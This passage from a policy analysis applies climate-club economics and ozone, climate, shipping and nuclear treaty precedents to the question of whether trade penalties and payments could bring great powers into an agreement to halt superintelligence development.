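| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten states join, each gets 50, compared with 9.5 if they all act alone. But a state that leaves gets 81.5, because it saves nearly all its own costs and keeps most of the benefit of everyone else's cuts. Members therefore keep leaving until only two or three remain. Nordhaus gets the same result for any number of states and any level of damage. Ten identical states would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

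Nordhaus leaves out side payments as a remedy because they can break up a coalition. Suppose three states share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on, so no division lasts. This is less of a problem if the payments follow a rule that members can't keep renegotiating.

### What a tariff changes

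Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join when the agreed carbon price is $25 and every other high-income country has joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on outsiders | 36.7 | −15.6 |
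| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but makes it $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff.

Avoiding the penalty accounts for less than a third of that change. By joining, the United States avoids a loss of $15.6 billion and earns $36.7 billion from tariffs on imports from the states still outside. Without that revenue, joining would be worth only $7.4 billion. The revenue shrinks as more states join, and the last state to join gets none. But until it joins, that state faces tariffs from every other state. Even a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only state outside.

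Nordhaus then ran the model for 15 regions, with target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 and tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined at a zero tariff. At a target of $25, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region, and at $50, a 5% tariff secured over 90% of the possible gains. But at $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join.

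Very demanding targets fail because they raise the cost of joining without raising the penalty for staying out. Costs in the equation rise with the square of the cuts, so quadrupling the target price makes the cuts sixteen times as expensive. Nordhaus also raises the assumed damage in line with the target. By that rough scaling, the American gain from staying out grows from $8.2 billion at a $25 target to about $131 billion at $100. The 4% tariff still offsets only $52.3 billion of that gain, so the United States stays out.

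The EU joined in 83% of the 40 combinations of target and tariff (excluding the zero tariff), the United States in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%. These percentages are the share of club designs each region would accept, including some very demanding ones, not the probability that it would join. Regions are more willing to join if they trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply. In an AI agreement, the states with frontier developers have the most to give up, so the United States and China would probably be among the least willing to join.

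### When outsiders retaliate

In Nordhaus's model, outsiders pay the tariff and do not retaliate. The treaty is supposed to come with changes to trade law that forbid retaliation, but it is a lot to expect a great power that has refused to sign the treaty to obey that ban.

In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let outsiders retaliate. A core of founders moves first, and the other states then decide whether to join. Members charge the agreed carbon price and trade freely with one another. They set whatever import and export taxes on outsiders serve them best, and outsiders do the same to them. These taxes typically add about 17% to the price of a traded product, much more than Nordhaus's tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then look for the highest carbon price at which every state still joins.

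| Founders | Share of world output | Highest carbon price with every state inside | Fall in global emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 26% | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | 46% | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | 64% | $89 | 28.0% |

For comparison, the ideal price in this model is $156, which would cut emissions by 41%. Adding China to the founders makes a large difference because its market adds to the penalty and nobody has to persuade it to join.

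When the EU and the United States start the club, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Canada and Turkey, join early. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. China joins in one of the later rounds, and India and Australia join last. So one great power does join a club it didn't found, though the club's price is far below the ideal.

Hagen and Schneider also allow retaliation, but they find that penalties can destroy a coalition. Their argument is easiest to follow with *N* identical states, *k* of them in the coalition. A tariff costs its target more than it earns the state that imposes it, so each state wants to be in a trade war with as few others as possible. A member is in a trade war with the *N* − *k* outsiders. If it left, it would instead be in one with the *k* − 1 remaining members. The tariffs encourage it to stay only if *k* − 1 is larger than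 *N* − *k*, so *k* must be larger than (*N* + 1)/2. With 15 states, the coalition needs at least nine members for penalties to help it. In a coalition of seven or fewer, penalties give each member a new reason to leave.

The same thing happens in their detailed trade model, which tests all 32,767 possible coalitions of 15 regions. Penalties start to help only when the coalition has well over half of world GDP. With climate damage of $25 a tonne and 2% tariffs on both sides, a region that started a club alone would lose between about $10 billion a year (the United States) and $30 billion (China), whereas without retaliation it would gain. A club of every region can still hold together, but having no club is now stable too. In most of their scenarios, a coalition that could have survived without tariffs falls apart once it introduces them. *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*,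 Hagen and Schneider's summary of the version they published in 2021, adds that the club cannot do without either Europe or the United States.

Since outsiders retaliate in both models, retaliation alone can't explain why the results differ. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the EU can bring in the whole world with only about a quarter of world output, because founders are not allowed to leave. The EU has to endure the trade war of the early rounds, and the model only requires that it end up better off than it was before the club existed. In Hagen and Schneider's model, the EU can leave, and it does so because its immediate losses make staying worse than quitting.

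The two clubs also have different terms for membership. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour set the carbon price low enough for the most reluctant state to accept. Hagen and Schneider's coalitions require more of their members as they grow, because each member takes into account the damage to all the others. Hagen and Schneider also use lower tariffs, of 10% or less.

The first model describes how far a club could get if its founders never gave up, and the second tests whether they would have reason to give up. Hagen and Schneider's model seems the better guide to the opening phase of a real coalition, because governments have to win elections and keep exporters in business during the trade war, and they can't be sure that everyone will eventually join.

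This result suggests a problem for the middle-power plan. The rich democracies and India together have about 34% of world GDP, enough to pass the plan's 20% activation threshold but well short of half. The coalition would therefore start its penalties at a size where retaliation drives members away, and would pass the halfway mark only after a great power had joined. The halfway threshold comes from climate costs and trade patterns, so it may be higher or lower for AI. But for a coalition facing two retaliating great powers, the early phase is still likely to be the most dangerous.

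The United States may be a special case. Böhringer and Rutherford modelled a trade war meant to force it back into the Paris climate agreement. Hagen and Schneider report their conclusion that even a trade war was not a credible threat, because the United States has too much market power.

### Asking less of most states, or offering them more

A club could also require less of most states, so that milder penalties are enough. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) divides the world into two tiers. A few founders in the first tier set their own carbon price, and all other states have to charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. This also encourages the founders to do more, because whenever they raise their price, the second tier has to raise its price too.

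In Iverson's main case, the founders, the EU and the United States, require second-tier members to charge about 42% of the founders' own carbon price. The world then makes about a third of the ideal emission cuts, compared with 7% when every state acts alone and 9% when the EU and the United States form an ordinary club that nobody else joins.

China would gain almost $70 billion a year in the second tier but lose about $10 billion in the first. The United States is the harder problem because it would slightly prefer to let the EU and the United Kingdom lead. The EU would have to threaten it with tariffs of more than 7% to make it charge the full first-tier price, while tariffs below 1% would be enough for the United Kingdom and Canada. If the founders made no threats against each other, the world would make only 16% of the ideal cuts.

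Iverson assumes that outsiders accept the tariffs without retaliating as long as the fraction they have to match is no larger than the founders' share of world GDP, a rule Iverson calls "ad hoc". States plausibly tolerate small demands more readily than large ones, but the model can't show at what point they would start to retaliate.

In an AI agreement, lighter rules would suit states without frontier developers, as Gilligan's result suggests, but would be a poor way to bring in China. In Iverson's club, the founders cut emissions more than the followers do, and every tonne a follower cuts still helps. But if the United States slowed its AI development a lot and China slowed only a little, China would get its best chance to overtake, so the United States would have no reason to agree.

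Rewarding members is another way to avoid a trade war. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares penalties on outsiders with technology sharing among members. The two work equally well in the simplest version of the model, but in the simulations technology sharing supports larger coalitions and leaves the world better off. An AI coalition could share existing models, and computing power for medicine or science, but it could hardly offer faster progress towards the systems it wants to stop.

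Zhu and colleagues also model how coalitions change over time. As the planet warms, cooperation becomes more valuable, but the gains from free-riding grow even faster, so coalitions shrink. After an abrupt climate shock, membership rises for a while and then falls again. If AI follows the same pattern, treaty supporters who are counting on a serious accident to bring governments together would have to get binding commitments signed quickly, before the alarm faded.

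### A toy calculation for AI

All these models are about climate change, where economists can estimate what a state gains by staying out of a treaty. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and whether trade penalties make states join depends heavily on that gain. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how.

A state joins if the penalty it avoids, plus the benefits of membership, is worth more to it than racing. Suppose that, in the race Abraham and colleagues modelled, a state that holds back while its rival accelerates has a one-in-four chance of winning. Accelerating then raises a state's chance of finishing first by 25 percentage points, whatever its rival does, so racing is worth a quarter of the difference in value between first and second prize. If the rival has already joined, the state must also subtract from the value of racing the harm that a race would cause, because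 it could prevent the race by holding back.

Suppose the coalition can impose a penalty worth 2% of the state's national income at first, and 4% once the rival great power is a member. Membership brings benefits worth 1%, and the state estimates the harm from a race at 3%. It joins if racing is worth less than 3% while its rival is still racing, or less than 5% once its rival has joined.

| Gap between first and second prize | Value of racing while the rival races | Does the state join? | Value of racing once the rival has joined | Does the state join? |
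|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | Yes | −1 | Yes |
| 20 | 5 | No | 2 | Yes |
| 40 | 10 | No | 7 | No |
| 100 | 25 | No | 22 | No |

While its rival is racing, a great power will join only if the gap is below 12. Once the rival has joined, it will join if the gap is below 32. Between 12 and 32, each great power would join if the other did, but neither would go first. More pressure might still move one of them, but letting both join on the same day would probably be cheaper. Above 32, a great power stays out even if the coalition includes its rival.

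The penalties in the toy calculation are large compared with those in the climate models. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion, which was about 0.1% of its GDP at the time and a twentieth of the toy calculation's initial penalty. A tariff of that size might change a government's mind about its power stations, but it would matter very little to a government that expected AI to decide which country dominates the century.

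The value of racing will rise if new AI models make the prize look larger. Evidence of danger lowers that value, but in this calculation only after the rival has joined, because until then the state expects to suffer the harm whatever it does.

Climate models also assume that damage builds up steadily, so one departure does only a little harm. Nordhaus points out that a catastrophic threshold would change this. A coalition might then survive the loss of one member but not several states joining and leaving. With AI, a single great power could cross the threshold alone. An AI coalition is therefore much less able than a climate club to tolerate a great power staying out, yet its penalties are weakest against great powers.

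### Tariffs can pay for themselves, but export bans cost sales

Climate clubs rely on tariffs partly because a small tariff can make the country that imposes it richer. When a large economy taxes imports, its people buy less of them, and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers. Hagen and Schneider explain that the gain from these lower prices rises in proportion to the tariff, while the loss from trade that no longer happens rises with the square of the tariff. So the country gains overall as long as the tariff is low and nobody retaliates. In Nordhaus's model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2% tariff on the rest of the world.

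This partly answers Barrett's worry that states won't carry out threats that would hurt them too. A government has a reason to follow through on a tariff that makes money. But that reason lasts only until the other side retaliates, so the threat is much less believable against a great power than against a small state.

A ban on exporting chips has no such advantage, because the seller loses a customer and the government collects nothing. Most sanctions are like this, according to a study by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott that Nordhaus cites.

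The coalition could tax exports of chips and chipmaking machines instead of banning them. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, a country with market power profits by charging foreigners more for its exports, and ASML has about as much market power in lithography as a company can have. But outsiders would still get chips and machines, so the AI race would continue. The tax is the better choice for a coalition that mainly wants revenue, but one that fears superintelligence has to choose the ban and accept the economic loss.

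Unlike a tariff, the ban also makes racing less promising. Suppose racing raises a state's chance of winning by 25 percentage points with access to chips, but by only 10 without it. In the toy calculation, the gap at which the state refuses to join then rises from 12 to 30, even though the rival is still racing and the penalty hasn't grown. This advantage lasts only until the state can make enough good chips of its own.

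Restrictions on AI products alone would probably do little. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour tested the climate equivalent, in which governments tax imports by their carbon content without offering to lift the tax if the exporter's government changes its policy. Added to each country's own carbon tax, these border taxes achieved only 3.4% of the further emission cuts possible with full cooperation. One reason is that most emissions come from things that countries don't trade. Nordhaus gives the example of American power stations, which export less than 1% of their electricity. Similarly, a government that builds AI for its own army or intelligence services exports none of it, so an import ban on AI services wouldn't affect the project. To put pressure on that government, the coalition would have to penalise the country's other trade as well.

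### Evidence that would show which model fits AI

The most useful evidence would be how founders behave once a great power retaliates. If they stay together and new members keep joining, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's assumption of a committed core is reasonable, but if they leave one by one, Hagen and Schneider are right to allow for that in their model. The 2025 dispute over shipping emissions counts somewhat against the optimists, because the International Maritime Organization postponed its decision for a year after American threats. But the threatened governments had not yet formed a club with its own penalties, and states that are only about to commit are probably more likely to give way than existing members.

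The models also differ on the order in which states join. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour expect membership to spread steadily, starting with the countries that sell most to the founders. Hagen and Schneider expect a club to lose members while it is small and gain them rapidly once it is large. The membership records of older treaties with trade penalties could show which pattern is more common. These records need careful reading because a founder's closest trading partners are often its allies and might have joined without any penalty.

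Evidence on how much governments value racing is harder to get. China has kept developing AI after years without the best American chips, which shows that it can bear the penalty. This doesn't show that it values racing more than anything a coalition could take away, because the chip controls have never come with a standing offer to lift them in return for inspections and limits. A coalition could find out more by making a small offer, such as a fixed number of chips for data centres that inspectors can visit, and seeing whether China accepts.

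## What ozone and climate agreements show about penalties and payments

Supporters of trade penalties often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members stopped trading those chemicals with outsiders, and every country in the world eventually joined. But members also paid developing countries to take part, so the treaty's success doesn't show whether the trade restrictions or the payments brought countries in. Later climate agreements give a better idea of what influences a major state, because some used payments, some used penalties and some used neither.

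### The ozone treaty's ban and its fund

The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosols, and halons, which put out fires. It took effect in January 1989, after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it.

The United States needed neither a penalty nor a payment. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other government acted, the limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The United States therefore did not face the free-rider problem, in which a country loses by acting alone. American companies such as DuPont were also developing substitutes that they could sell once CFCs were off the market.

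China and India had much less reason to join. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* reports that fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned a refrigerator, and that China had invested in twelve CFC plants to change that. India's CFC use was growing by 30% a year. A common CFC cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while the leading substitute was projected to cost $3 a pound in 1994 and would require new equipment.

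The members used a trade ban, a grace period and a fund to bring such countries in. The ban dates from 1987, and the members strengthened it in 1990. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), the revised text from the UN Environment Programme, sets these stages for the original CFCs and halons:

| Date | What members had to do |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | Stop importing the chemicals from outsiders |
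| January 1993 | Stop exporting the chemicals to outsiders |
| Within a year of agreeing a list | Stop importing products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators |
| By January 1994 | Decide whether to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them |

The members later decided the last of these bans was not feasible, because inspectors can't tell from a circuit board which solvent cleaned it. A ban on products made with foreign AI would face the same difficulty.

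A non-member could escape the ban by meeting the treaty's limits and reporting its data. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it adopted the limits anyway to protect its exports. It received nothing from the treaty's fund, so its compliance is good evidence that the ban could work without payments.

The grace period let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person delay compliance by ten years. This made joining easier but weakened the treaty. Talbot reports that CFC production would have more than doubled if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia had joined and used the exemption.

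In 1990 the members decided to set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes. It was to provide $160 million over its first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Both countries also demanded access to the new technology. They did not get the patents, but they won a promise that if a developing country complained that money or technology had not arrived, members would not start non-compliance procedures against it while they considered the complaint.

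The United States opposed a new fund until two weeks before the meeting, when it relented after European governments agreed to support one. The members added a clause saying that the fund set no precedent.

### What brought in China and India

China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The treaty had included the trade ban since 1987, but both countries joined only after they were offered money. In 1989, China's environment commissioner had said that China would not take part without support. Judging by timing alone, the fund seems to have mattered more than the ban.

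Scott Barrett gives the ban more credit. The summary of Barrett (2009) in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* attributes the treaty's success partly to "credible sanctions." Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each country that joined shrank the market left to those outside, until a tipping point all but forced them to join. On this view, the ban's early failure to move China is weak evidence against it, because only 57 countries had joined the original protocol by the time members created the fund, and the ban would have hurt much more once most of the world had joined.

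This is convincing for countries that relied on trade, like Taiwan. It is less convincing for China and India, which had huge home markets and could make CFCs themselves. Their exporters would have suffered, but a government could have decided that cheap refrigerators for its own people mattered more.

The first payment seems to support Barrett. Talbot reports that India's share was $40 million, while its government thought the switch might cost $600 million. But India was also accepting the fund's promise to cover agreed costs for as long as the phase-out lasted, and the fund has since approved billions of dollars in aid. The most likely explanation is that the ban gave China and India a reason to negotiate, and the fund determined when they joined and on what terms.

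Cheap substitutes, the main rival explanation for the treaty's success, did make a complete phase-out possible, because neither a ban nor a fund would have persuaded countries to give up refrigeration. But substitutes alone can't explain why Taiwan adopted the limits without aid while India insisted on receiving it. The International Science Council credits the trade limits, the extra time and the fund together. That seems right for the treaty as a whole, though the three measures influenced different countries.

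The statistical evidence is inconclusive. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) found few rigorous studies of the Montreal Protocol's effects. The paper itself studies regional trade agreements, 44 of which contain clauses on ozone. Countries in such agreements ratified later amendments to the protocol faster, which suggests that governments wanted to protect their access to trade. But the ozone clauses also restrained the use of ozone-depleting chemicals, whether or not trading partners could enforce the clauses. Governments may have agreed to clauses that they already intended to follow.

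An agreement to halt superintelligence would have no equivalent of the new refrigerants. AI companies could sell medical tools or existing models instead, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power would not see these as substitutes.

### The ban returns for a new set of chemicals

By 2014, every country had ratified the protocol and its first four amendments, so the trade ban no longer applied to any country. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 made the ban relevant again, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains. Kigali limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. From 2033, Kigali's members must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not accepted the limits.

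China and India joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022, more than ten years before the ban begins. The threat may still have mattered, because manufacturers plan years ahead. American companies lobbied for ratification partly to protect their export markets, and the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. But Congress had already ordered a similar reduction in HFCs in 2020, so joining required few additional cuts. China and India also got later deadlines and access to the fund.

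The combination of penalties and payments worked a second time with Kigali, but this doesn't tell us which of the two was responsible. The American vote is encouraging for supporters of trade penalties, but the companies facing the penalty had substitutes to sell and wanted the treaty. American AI companies would be much less likely to lobby for a ban on their most valuable future product.

### Kyoto's threshold and Russia's price

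The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels, and set no limits for developing countries. States that stayed out faced no penalty. Before the negotiations ended, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001.

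According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, one American concern was that factories would move to countries without emissions limits. A trade ban might have made it more costly to stay outside the agreement, but that cost would have had to exceed the cost of actually cutting fossil fuel use, and fossil fuels had no cheap substitute at the time.

After the American refusal, the treaty's supporters could not bring it into force without Russia. Kyoto needed 55 countries to ratify, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions and Russia for 17.4%, so without both, the rest could reach only 46.5%.

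The other members had already made joining easy for Russia. Its emissions limit was its 1990 level, but its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, and by 2005 its emissions were 28.7% below the limit. Russia could sell the unused permits to other countries, though they were worth less without the United States as a buyer.

In May 2004, the EU offered help on another issue by agreeing terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin said that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty took effect the following February. The timing suggests a side payment, although the two sides announced no formal exchange and Russia might eventually have ratified for the permits alone. Russia didn't join the WTO until 2012, so the EU's support was valuable to Moscow years before Russia became a member.

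Russia's ratification saved the Kyoto Protocol without requiring Russia to cut its emissions. Barrett describes a similar problem with Canada and Japan, which insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before ratifying. Nordhaus worried that side payments could break up a coalition, but Kyoto's concessions kept its members together and reduced what they had to do.

Canada's emissions were about 30% above its Kyoto Protocol target in 2005. The country announced its withdrawal in 2011 and left a year later without penalty.

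Designers of an AI agreement could avoid giving any one latecomer a veto like Russia's by letting several combinations of countries meet the entry threshold. The middle-power plan formally does this, but India could still use its strong position under the population test to ask for weaker rules as well as money.

The EU also offered to do more if others did the same. Barrett lists a carbon tax in 1992, an offer at Kyoto to cut emissions by 15%, and a 2007 offer to cut them by 30% instead of 20%. The other industrialised countries rejected the first two, and Barrett doubted that the third would do better. Other governments could refuse these offers and still benefit from whatever cuts the EU made. A conditional AI pause between the United States and China might work better, because a country that refused would have to keep racing the other instead of benefiting from its restraint.

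### Paris, where leaving costs little

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it or leaving the agreement. Almost every country joined. The United States and China helped by announcing their targets together in 2014 and joining on the same day in 2016. This somewhat supports the view that a deal between the two great powers can bring in everyone else, though the Paris Agreement required much less of countries than a halt to AI development would.

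American membership in the Paris Agreement has since changed with the president. Trump announced a withdrawal in 2017 that took effect in November 2020. Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump took the country out again in January 2026. That month, his administration also announced that it would leave the 1992 climate convention, on which the agreement depends.

No other country left the Paris Agreement during the first American absence. This suggests that a great power can leave without others following if the remaining members have little to gain by leaving. It is weaker evidence about treaties with burdensome obligations, because Paris members can stay and reduce their efforts instead.

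In *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (April 2026), Mavroidis and Tarr blamed the Paris Agreement's reliance on "name and shame" for its failure to stop emissions growing. Global carbon dioxide emissions reached a record 37.6 billion tonnes in 2024. Nearly universal membership was not enough to stop the growth, though emissions might have grown even faster without the agreement.

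Mavroidis and Tarr want to replace pledges with a climate club. Members would add up to 10% to tariffs on most imports from outsiders, and more to those on carbon-intensive goods. Members that missed their interim targets would also face tariffs, and a fund would help poorer members. They hope the club would grow as the Montreal Protocol did, but accept that it might need the United States to join, or at least not retaliate.

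### When Europe put pressure on great powers

There is one good example of such pressure working on the United States. In 2002, it imposed tariffs on steel imports, and a WTO panel and an appeals body ruled the tariffs illegal. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to start.

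Barrett uses this case to show that a penalty can work without anyone having to impose it. American companies that bought steel also wanted the tariffs gone, so the EU was not the only source of pressure. Still, the EU's threat was believable, and Washington could meet its demand by dropping one policy. The United States also wanted to keep the benefits of WTO membership. An AI coalition would ask for much more from a government that had not accepted its rules.

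The EU had less success with airlines. From January 2012, it required any airline using its airports to have permits for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over other countries or the ocean. The immediate cost was small because airlines got most permits free, but China and the United States objected to the EU regulating their airlines outside its territory. China told its airlines not to comply and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to forbid American airlines from taking part.

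In November 2012, the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents, saying it wanted to give the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, time to agree a worldwide scheme. Governments agreed one in 2016, under which airlines pay for emission reductions elsewhere to offset growth in their own emissions above a baseline. The United States took part from the start in 2021, while China and India stayed out of the voluntary phase, which lasts until the end of 2026.

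The EU's charge may have hastened this agreement, but governments had been discussing aviation emissions for years, and airlines preferred one set of rules to many. The agreement was also weaker than the EU had wanted. European governments backed down when China threatened one of their largest exporters, and middle powers should expect similar retaliation if they penalise AI development.

The EU's carbon border levy has lasted longer. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, aluminium and cement have been liable for a charge on the carbon emitted in making them. The charge is lower if the exporting country has collected a carbon price. For example, if Europe's price is €75 a tonne and the exporter has paid €10 a tonne at home, the importer owes €65 a tonne. The exporter's government can reduce the EU charge by raising its own carbon price, and it keeps the revenue.

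This gives other governments a reason to cooperate. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and India has been building its own. But China had started planning its market long before the levy, so Europe may have influenced the market's timing and coverage more than the decision to create it. Some governments have also continued to resist the levy. India has called it unfair, Russia has challenged it at the WTO, and the EU promised the United States in August 2025 to work on applying it more flexibly.

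Barrett separates charges that protect a member's industry from penalties designed to make outsiders join. The EU levy is mainly the first kind, and Mavroidis and Tarr, like Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, find such levies too weak to change much abroad. The levies' limited purpose probably makes them easier to defend, because a government can say it treats foreign and domestic companies alike. An AI coalition could use the same defence if it held foreign AI services to the same safety tests as its own companies.

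### When the United States threatened supporters of a shipping charge

Great powers can also use economic pressure to stop an agreement from forming. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. Under the draft, ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would pay into an international fund (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries. American diplomats walked out and threatened "reciprocal measures," but 63 delegations supported the draft.

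The direct cost to Americans would have been small, at about $15 per person a year by 2030. Zaritsky and Patrick think Washington objected more to an international body collecting and spending the money than to the cost. The United States, the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, also wanted the rules to count that fuel towards compliance, a change that could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year in sales.

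The threats became much more specific before the vote on final adoption in October 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) reported that possible measures included sanctions on individual officials, visa restrictions for ships' crews and extra port fees. Countries that supported the framework could also lose out on US government contracts. S&P Global quoted Trump as saying the United States would "not adhere to it in any way, shape, or form."

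Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay, which passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Since 49 countries opposed the delay, at least 14 of the framework's 63 earlier supporters did not vote against it. The proposal would have failed if five of the countries that voted for it had voted against it instead.

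Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that some delegates blamed the failure on "outside pressures" more than on the text itself. That is plausible for Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries exposed to American port fees. China is a less obvious case because it can retaliate. It later asked for more flexibility on other technologies, such as wind propulsion, so it may have wanted changes to the framework regardless of the threats.

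*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that 38 countries that spoke at IMO talks in September 2026 still wanted to keep carbon pricing, while 17 opposed it. Adopting the framework would require a two-thirds majority of the treaty members voting. The 38 supporters made up 69% of the countries that took a side, so even if those countries were representative of the voting members, a few defections could have defeated the framework.

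On 4 December, the IMO ended another week of talks without a vote. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out. Negotiators will work on a new text in April 2027. The rules could not take effect before 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

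The new text is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text replaces two sets of targets with one, at least at first, and leaves the figures undecided. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. The EU, China, Brazil and small island states still favour the original framework as the IMO's main climate measure.

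The threats, together with opposition from oil producers, therefore delayed and weakened the agreement without changing what most governments wanted. They also required little of the United States, because supporters retreated before it had to carry out the penalties. A middle-power AI agreement would face the same danger while countries were still signing it.

A coalition can reduce this danger by acting within its own jurisdiction instead of asking a global body for permission. The EU has charged ships for their emissions since 2024, including half the emissions from voyages between EU and non-EU ports, and has continued despite the deadlock at the IMO. Members of an AI coalition could also control their own chip exports and data centres without a UN vote. They would still face retaliation, but opponents could not block their controls by winning a motion to adjourn.

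### The cases side by side

| Case | Instrument | Target | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, trade ban | Ban on trade with outsiders | States that relied on trade, such as Taiwan | Taiwan adopted the limits without joining | Substitutes made compliance affordable |
| Montreal Protocol, payments | Fund, technology and ten extra years | China and India | Joined in 1991 and 1992 | The trade ban became more costly as others joined |
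| Kigali Amendment | Future trade ban, fund and later deadlines for developing countries | China, India and the United States | Joined in 2021 and 2022 | Substitutes were available, and US law already required similar cuts |
| Kyoto Protocol, no penalty | None for staying out | United States | Stayed out | The cuts might have been too costly even with a penalty |
| Kyoto Protocol, side payment | Surplus permits and EU support on WTO entry | Russia | Ratified in 2004 without having to cut emissions | The permits alone might have been enough |
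| Paris Agreement | None | United States | Joined, left, returned and left again | Changes of president explain each move |
| US steel tariffs | Threatened EU tariffs | United States | Lifted its tariffs in 2003 | American steel buyers also wanted them lifted |
| EU aviation charge | Charge on whole flights | Foreign airlines, including Chinese and American ones | EU suspended it for intercontinental flights; a weaker global scheme followed | Governments were already discussing a scheme |
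| EU carbon border levy | Import charge, reduced by carbon prices paid abroad | Exporters to the EU | China expanded its carbon market; several governments objected | China had planned its market before the levy |
| IMO shipping framework | US threats of sanctions, port fees and visa limits | Governments supporting the framework | Adoption postponed in 2025; weaker text in 2026 | Oil producers opposed it, and some supporters wanted changes |

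## How rival nuclear powers came to share a non-proliferation regime

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for AI than refrigerants or carbon, because the governments that had to agree were military rivals and expected the technology to make them stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union took 22 years to get from their first proposals to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The first American plan would eventually have eliminated all nuclear weapons, but the NPT let both countries keep theirs.

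### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give them up. A new international authority would control the world's uranium, run every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could carry out less dangerous work under licence. Violations would be easy to recognise because any dangerous plant controlled by a government would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

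Most of the plan came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and the committee's advisers. Baruch's main addition was punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He thought a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

The plan would have taken effect in this order:

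1. Governments agree on a charter, and the authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
2. The authority takes over dangerous activities in stages, and the United States releases more information at each stage.
3. Once the controls and penalties are working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

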